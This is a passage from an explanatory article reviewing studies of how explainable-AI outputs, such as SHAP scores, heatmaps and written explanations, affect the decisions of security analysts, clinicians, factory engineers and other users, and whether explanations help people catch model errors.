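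| Permitted traffic from developers | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's server | 9 | 5 |
| Routine Windows connectivity check | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi traffic | 9 | 3 |
| Quarantined malicious script | 10 | 4 |

Eleven analysts correctly dismissed the developers' traffic, but only one could give the reason, that a firewall rule allowed it. Some said it felt normal. Experience and confidence did not predict who would explain well. The analysts who did best compared several fields in the logs and looked up the machines in the centre's equipment database.

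Many analysts complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or that database, and they could not find it in time. A tool could have helped by displaying "this address belongs to the scheduled scanner" beside the alarm, which requires a database lookup but no explanation method.

The result also casts doubt on the common practice of judging explanations by asking analysts whether a model's reasons match their own. The analysts' reasons may be wrong more often than not, so an explanation that differs from theirs could be the better one.

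The 39% may understate what the analysts knew. They had about five minutes for each alarm, could not consult colleagues, and may have lacked practice writing explanations. The researchers marked strictly, rejecting answers such as "this is suspicious" or a copy of the alarm's title. They also describe the Windows check as a false alarm in most of the paper but as a true one in a footnote, so the figures for that alarm are less certain. All 12 analysts worked at one centre.

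### Predictions in a clinic

Sometimes a more detailed output makes a separate explanation unnecessary. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* describes a development team that expected clinicians to need SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM. During field tests, the clinicians instead relied on a graph of the model's predictions for successive five-second windows. Someone on the project concluded that the output alone had convinced them.

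The graph shows when the output was high and how consistently, which a clinician can compare with their own observations. A single overall score would hide a brief peak among many low values. The graph does not identify any features.

The clinicians usually agreed with the model. In one case where they disagreed, most of the predictions were above the 35% cut-off, and the clinicians still took them into account. This shows that the graph influenced their thinking, but such influence can make a decision worse as well as better.

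*Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) surveyed 32 practitioners, most of them nurses, about explanations for a model that predicts hospital deaths from clinical notes. The survey found that showing similar past patients closely matches how practitioners already reason from experience. For intensive care and surgery, they preferred explanations that give the key information quickly. These are stated preferences about one kind of prediction, and the participants were not using the model to treat patients.

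### Engineers improving a chip factory

The best evidence that feature attributions can lead to useful action comes from process engineers, who had more time than any of the people above and could test their ideas. For *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) worked with Hitachi ABB, which makes power semiconductors in Switzerland. One of its transistor chips goes through 200 manufacturing steps, and some batches had far more faulty chips than others.

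The researchers trained a model of boosted decision trees to predict the yield, the share of chips that pass the final test, from 3,614 measurements on each of 957 batches. They kept another 240 batches for checking. They then combined the measurements' SHAP scores (φ) for each manufacturing step:

Importance of step k = Σ (average of |φⱼ| over all batches)

The sum covers every measurement j that belongs to step k. Ignoring the sign prevents scores that raise the yield from cancelling scores that lower it. The result was negligible for 159 of the 200 steps. The highest values were 4.18 for a step that implants impurities into the silicon and 2.30 for a step that etches its surface.

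The engineers could not act on the scores alone, because nobody could set the measurements in these two steps directly. The engineers pointed out that the measurements could depend on which machine did the work, and that they could change the machine. The researchers averaged the SHAP scores for each machine and found large differences. For example, the best etching machine averaged 1.57 and the worst averaged −13.48.

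The company then ran an experiment on a new batch of 24 wafers, the silicon discs that it later cuts into chips. It divided them into four groups of six and treated them identically except for the machines used for these two steps. The yields are on a scale from 0 to 100 that conceals the company's real figures.

| Implantation machine | Etching machine | Scaled yield |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | Worst | 38.2 |
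| Best | Worst | 50.6 |
| Worst | Best | 85.7 |
| Best | Best | 86.0 |

Changing the etching machine produced almost all of the improvement, even though implantation had the higher importance score. The score is an average over past batches, and the company had used the worst implantation machines more often than the worst etching machines. A high score therefore identified a step that had caused a lot of trouble, but not the change that would help the next batch most.

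Comparing the best machines with the worst exaggerates the benefit, because the factory did not normally use the worst ones for everything. The two changes together reduced the yield loss by 21.7% compared with the average past batch. This figure comes from six wafers, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

Afterwards, the company's experts suggested physical causes. The poor implantation machines tended to contaminate the wafers with particles, and the loading mechanism on one type of etching machine scratched them. The scores had identified only the steps and the machines, so someone who knew the equipment had to supply the cause, as with the worn bearing in the pump.

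Hitachi ABB later used the method on another chip, and that chip's yield loss fell by 51.3% between the first half of 2020 and the summer of that year. This was a simple before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the factory may have contributed. The experiment on the first chip rules out most such alternatives, but it tested the machines rather than the explanations. Engineers without SHAP might have found the same faults, though some evidence suggests otherwise, since a standard linear model gave no weight to the etching step and the company's usual tools had missed both steps that the method picked out for the second chip.

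*AI Explainability 360* (2021), which describes a software toolkit for explanations, gives a similar account. Engineers at another chip maker wanted a decision tree because they were comfortable reading one. The toolkit's developers used a more accurate neural network to improve a small tree. Its top features included certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. The engineers controlled some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. This account comes from the product's own developers and gives much less detail than the Hitachi ABB study.

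Like the pulp operators, the engineers at Hitachi ABB started from importance scores and were looking for something to change. But they treated the scores as a list of possible causes and used a batch of wafers to test which ones were real. A control-room operator with a drifting process can't run a controlled experiment before adjusting it.

### Expected values, past cases and confidence

People in several of these workplaces asked for information that feature scores leave out. The table uses invented figures to show how a plant could provide it for the pump.

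| Information | What the pump operator might see | What the plant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Location | "Largest deviation: casing temperature, pump 3" | Sensor names in plain words |
| Expected and actual values | "85°C; normally 60°C at this load" | A model or record of normal operation |
| Past cases | "Similar alarm on 4 May: blocked cooling, filter replaced" | Repair records linked to alarms |
| Confidence | "8 of the last 10 alarms like this were real" | The outcome of each alarm |
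| A way to respond | "Report a faulty sensor" | Someone to read the reports |

Most of the power-plant operators rated the comparison of actual and expected readings "absolutely helpful". Their control system doesn't display it, so they have to look up a sensor's limits in one place and compare them with the readings in another. The autoencoder already produces an estimate of normal readings, so the comparison needs no extra calculation. But it is only approximate, because the expected readings come from the network rather than from an independent measurement.

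The operators also liked seeing which conventional alarms had sounded during an anomaly, though the researchers had doubted that this would add anything because the control system already showed every alarm. Finding the relevant alarms there took time, and operators sometimes have to decide quickly. Less experienced field operators might not recognise the coded sensor names, so the team added translations after the interviews.

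Past anomalies were useful mainly when somebody had investigated them. Dix and colleagues give the example of an anomaly that resembles one from two weeks earlier, when a field operator found a clogged coal mill. Boxberg's field operators keep a log of repairs, but the dashboard can't suggest a fix until the log is connected to the anomalies.

Confidence was harder to present. The dashboard in the copper and pulp plants showed the range past values had fallen in, to indicate how far to rely on the forecast. Some operators thought they were supposed to keep the process within that range. Even after the researchers corrected this misunderstanding, operators generally did not use the range to judge the forecast. A security manager told Rastogi and colleagues that a percentage would mean more with some context about how the system had produced it.

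Operators care whether a model is right. A few in the copper and pulp plants said they would trust it less if its forecasts did not come true, and the staff Eriksson and Grov interviewed wanted to know how well a rule or model had performed. A count of recent correct and incorrect alarms may therefore be easier to use than a probability, although none of these studies compared the two.

### Correcting the model

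Operators who notice a mistake often want to report it to the system. Some analysts in the study by Suh and colleagues assumed that SHAP and LIME would retrain the model and correct its errors, but neither method changes the model. A screen that displays an explanation should make clear whether anything will happen when a user disagrees with it.

*eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators* (Hashmati, Wärnberg et al., 2025) reports interviews with five control-room operators at a pulp mill where an earlier AI interface with a feedback feature had failed. The operators wanted to give feedback briefly and directly, much as they would to a colleague but without having to be tactful. One suggested that the system reply with a question or propose something else to try. Whether they would bother giving feedback depended heavily on seeing that it made a difference. They were describing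 what they wanted from a future system, so the interviews don't show that they would keep giving feedback for months.

Feedback can also damage a model. The Boxberg dashboard let operators confirm or reject each anomaly, and this feature worried them more than anything else on the screen. They feared that "chronic dissenters" would reject everything and that the retrained model would then stop reporting real faults. Colleagues might also write conflicting comments explaining the same anomaly, leaving the next shift to work out which was right.

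The security analysts' results suggest both worries are reasonable. If operators judged alarms as accurately as those analysts did, about one label in six would be wrong or missing, and most of the stated causes would be wrong or too vague to use. A plant could still use the labels after a second person checked them against the repair record. It should probably treat the stated causes as leads to investigate and keep them out of the training data until someone confirms them.

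The plant may not need to ask for forecast labels. The pulp mill eventually measures Kappa, so software can compare each forecast with the result. Operators can add information that the measurements leave out, such as that somebody knocked a sensor during cleaning. But the operators who thought the model controlled the plant might hesitate to report this, fearing that their comment would immediately change the process.

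## Whether explanations improve decisions and debugging

LinkedIn's sales tests could not measure what an explanation adds to a prediction. To measure that, researchers need two groups who do the same task with the same model, one that sees only the model's output and one that also sees the explanation.

### What an explanation adds to a prediction

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled results from 27 articles on tasks where each decision is either right or wrong. About 7,700 people took part in studies comparing explanations with a model alone, and about 4,600 in studies comparing them with no help. The table gives the average gain in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary from person to person. The last column gives the chance that a random person with explanations outscores a random person without them,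 assuming scores follow a normal distribution. This chance would be 50% if explanations made no difference, and is calculated as Φ(gain/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Model with explanations, compared with | Gain | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.52 | 64% |
| The model alone | 0.09 | 52.5% |
| The model alone, studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | 51.4% |
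| The model alone, studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 58% |

People clearly do better with a model's predictions and explanations than on their own, but most of the gain comes from the predictions. Adding explanations to the predictions gave a further gain of 0.09 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). The true figure is probably lower, because the gain in the soundest studies was 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had earlier pooled nine articles and found no effect of explanations beyond that of predictions alone.

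The type of explanation made no clear difference. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance.

Few single experiments are large enough to detect a gain of 0.09 standard deviations. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level requires about 1,900 people in each group. With ten operators in each group, as in the pump's acceptance test, a plant could reliably detect only a gain of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. Such a test may be sensitive enough for the pump message, which tells operators to do something they might otherwise skip. But if a plant adds a chart of SHAP scores and sees no difference in a test this small, the result is only weak evidence that the chart doesn't help.

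Haag attributes about half of the variation in results to real differences between tasks rather than to sampling error, and most of it came from five unusual results. An engineer therefore can't assume that the average applies to a particular control room.

### Agreement and error recovery

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how people use a model. When the model is right, a person gets the answer right only by agreeing with it. When the model is wrong, the person has to reject its answer and find the right one, which is error recovery. So

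Accuracy = a × agreement + (1 − a) × error recovery

where a is the model's accuracy and agreement is the share of its right answers that the person accepts. Reliance is appropriate when both agreement and error recovery are high.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured both rates with 80 students who answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test. Each student saw ten questions, and the model, ChatGPT-5, was right on six of them.

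| What students saw | Agreement | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

For the last row, the formula gives 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%. The model's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 points over predictions alone. Sixteen of these points came from accepting more of the model's right answers and eight from correcting more of its wrong ones. This group was also the only one to beat the model's own accuracy of 60%. The questions and the explanations were both arguments in words, so students could probably follow the model's reasoning and sometimes see where it failed. They still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

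With a better model, the same habits could make the results less accurate than the model alone. People improve on a model only if they correct more wrong answers than they reject right ones. At the rates in the last row, the students would do so only if the model's accuracy were below about 81%. If the model were right 95% of the time, the students' accuracy would be 87%. People might adjust to a better model, but a team should measure both rates before assuming that a human check makes the system safer.

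Explanations did not help with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. In a study of 100 students, those working alone scored 24.6%, while those given a prediction scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. No form of extra information did significantly better than the prediction by itself. Students given written explanations recovered from 16.2% of wrong predictions, compared with 37.5% for students shown probabilities, though this difference could be due to chance. The two groups also faced different mistakes, because the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialised network.

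In a separate study, 27 students attempted puzzles first without help, then with a prediction, and then with an explanation as well. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the prediction and stayed about the same (48.8%) with the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the prediction and 3.81 after the explanation. A team that measured only confidence would have wrongly concluded that the explanations improved the students' answers.

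The groups were small, and the logic study had no group without a model. For that study, the paper also reports the same test statistic for error recovery and accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying mistake.

### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can make people agree with a model more without helping them tell when it is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Participants saw a prediction from GPT-4o, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

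Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the model more often with a neutral explanation than with none, whether its predictions were right or wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations didn't increase reliance further, and people took longer to decide after reading them.

The formula shows why accuracy barely moved. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong prediction leaves the right one, so each additional wrong prediction a person accepts is one fewer recovery. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and people accept 5 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong predictions. Accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. If they instead accept 10 points more of the wrong predictions, and still 5 more of the right ones, the gain shrinks to half a point. Overall accuracy then barely changes, even though people catch fewer of the model's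 mistakes.

*Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, found opposing effects in an experiment where 200 people classified prices with AI advice. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, and people who found it transparent were less likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. But these people also considered the AI more competent and more responsible for the decision, and both attitudes were associated with accepting more wrong advice. These links depend on how participants rated the system, so they are weaker evidence of cause than a comparison between randomly assigned groups.

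### When checking is cheap

Some of the best evidence in favour of explanations comes from a Siemens factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers inspected pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker saw a model's quality score and a picture of a faultless board, and some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. In a similar experiment in the same paper, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Both experiments measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on faulty and faultless cases, so nobody could score well by approving everything.

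| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers improved on every measure. They took about five seconds per picture with or without the heatmap, and 73% of those who had it beat the model's balanced accuracy of 95.6%. The radiologists found no more lesions with the heatmap, but they raised fewer false alarms because they accepted more of the model's correct predictions. But they also overruled fewer of its wrong predictions, so a hospital that wanted radiologists to catch the model's mistakes would have little reason to add the heatmap.

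The difference may be due to how much effort checking takes. A factory worker can quickly compare the marked spot with the same spot on the faultless board, but a radiologist who knows where to look still has to judge whether a shadow is a lesion. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes research in which people weighed the effort of examining the AI's advice against the benefit of a correct answer. On this account, an explanation helps if it makes a mistake quick to spot, but people will tend to skip checking it if that takes as long as doing the task.

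Like the factory heatmap, the pump alarm's message is quick to check, because the operator can measure the casing to see whether the temperature reading is right. A chart of SHAP scores for the same alarm gives the operator nothing to measure.

In both of Senoner's experiments, 14% of the pictures showed a defect or lesion, a higher share than participants would normally see at work. Someone who finds one bad board in a thousand may look less carefully at the heatmap, so a factory should repeat the experiment at its usual defect rate.

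### Models with a consistent fault

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that tested whether explanations protect people from a biased model, as regulators sometimes hope. Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues gave 457 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and test results, and asked them to judge the likely causes. Without a model, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate.

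| Model | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Image-based explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model. That improvement could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points. A moderate benefit is still possible, but the explanations clearly didn't undo the harm. In Jabbour's account, clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A heatmap over the wrong part of an X-ray is a warning only to a reader who knows that the location is wrong and that this matters.

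Other medical results suggest a small benefit. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions and to 88.5% when heatmaps were added, but the additional gain from heatmaps was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers tested only correct advice. In that design, anything that makes people agree with the advice more often will improve accuracy, so the study can't show whether explanations help people recover from wrong advice.

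### Practice and feedback

Most of these experiments are short, and participants seldom learn whether they were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies and found that only 10 had given people the correct answer after each case. When people received explanations but no feedback, person and model together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30 better, though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

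No study in the set assigned feedback at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways too. Marusich and colleagues told people after every decision whether they had been right, and explanations still did not improve accuracy, although 20 decisions may be too few to learn from. Plant operators have longer to learn because they work with the same alarm for years, and the plant can tell them what the technicians found after each alarm.

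People can also study explanations of a model before they start using it. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German estate agents predicted apartment prices and 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted loan repayments. For each case, they chose whether to make the prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who had first studied SHAP plots of the AI's overall logic, with three examples, became better at judging their own ability and delegated more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when the AI's logic differed from their own, which made them less overconfident. Unlike most of the uses of explanations above, this one did not require the professionals to read an explanation for every case.

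### Finding faults in a model

Developers have more time than operators and can test their suspicions, so explanations ought to help them more, but having the tools doesn't guarantee this. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about SHAP and a tool for additive models. They found that data scientists overtrusted and misused the tools, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

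Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a fault the developer doesn't know about. A spurious signal is something in the training data that predicts the answer but is unrelated to the task, like the tags on the horse pictures. They planted three kinds in X-rays and dog photographs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the signal to other pictures switched its prediction to the expected class more than 85% of the time.

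Heatmaps usually marked the tag or stripes when the picture contained them, but not the blur. They also tended to mark a tag that the model ignored, which could lead a developer to look for a fault that doesn't exist. On pictures without a tag, the heatmaps of faulty and sound models differed, with similarity scores of 0.32 to 0.42 out of 1 for three of the four methods. But a developer could use this difference only with a sound copy of the model for comparison.

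The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings for the faulty model.

| Help | Not told about possible signals | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
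| Concept-based explanation | 3 | 2 |

Explanations lowered people's opinion of the faulty model, but only those who had both a warning and the concept-based method tended to reject it. That method measures how much a prediction depends on an idea the user names, such as stripes, so it can confirm a problem only if someone already suspects it.

Nobody had suspected the horse tags either, but they were common enough that researchers came across them in the heatmaps. The hardest test in Adebayo and colleagues' study assumes that the developer sees only pictures without the signal. A developer can reduce this problem by generating explanations for many cases, including unusual ones, and using software to group similar heatmaps.

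*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to this work with a measure that applies to every type of explanation, and argues that some types may detect unknown signals after all. More recent results on language models are discouraging, since the activation-reading tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested did not help find the causes of everyday mistakes.

### Alternatives to explaining

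A team that wants people to catch more of a model's mistakes can try methods other than explanations, some of which take less work. The simplest is to show the model's probability for each answer. In the puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, people shown probabilities had the highest accuracy and error recovery, but not by a significant margin. On the logic questions, showing probabilities did no better than showing predictions alone, because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Raees and Papangelis list uncertainty displays among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance, while Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier work in which showing uncertainty improved decisions. Before showing probabilities, a team should at least check that predictions marked 90% are right about 90% of the time.

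Another option is to have people decide before they see the model's answer. This is one form of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they accept advice. Raees and Papangelis report that cognitive forcing improved appropriate reliance, as did a second opinion, but 20 of their 22 experiments used novices. Recording the first answer also shows whether people changed their answer after seeing the model's or had already reached the same one. In the staged puzzle study, when the model's answer differed from theirs, the students who had been least sure adopted the model's 82% of the time, compared with 36% for the most confident. Deciding first takes time, however. A radiologist can read an X-ray before seeing the software's result, but an operator with five minutes can't write a diagnosis before looking at the alarm.

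A team can also let the model decide the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to people. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened in the puzzle study if software had accepted the model's answer whenever the gap between its two highest probabilities was large enough, and otherwise kept the student's. Agreement would have been 95.0% and error recovery 31.2%, for an overall score of 69.5% (0.6 × 95.0% + 0.4 × 31.2%), compared with the students' actual 60.5%. This calculation used existing answers, so it is a benchmark and doesn't test how people behave when they handle only the difficult cases.

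This approach is most attractive when the model is better than the people. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, for example, a model detected a severe lung condition on chest X-rays with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for physicians. But nobody reviews the cases that the software decides, so its confident mistakes go uncaught. If a lender automated its clearest refusals, the GDPR would also require it to explain those fully automated decisions to European applicants.

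A plant can test selective automation on its past records before changing anything. The test requires the model's probability for each alarm, the operator's decision and what the technicians found. An engineer can then calculate how many failing pumps the software would have left running at each threshold.
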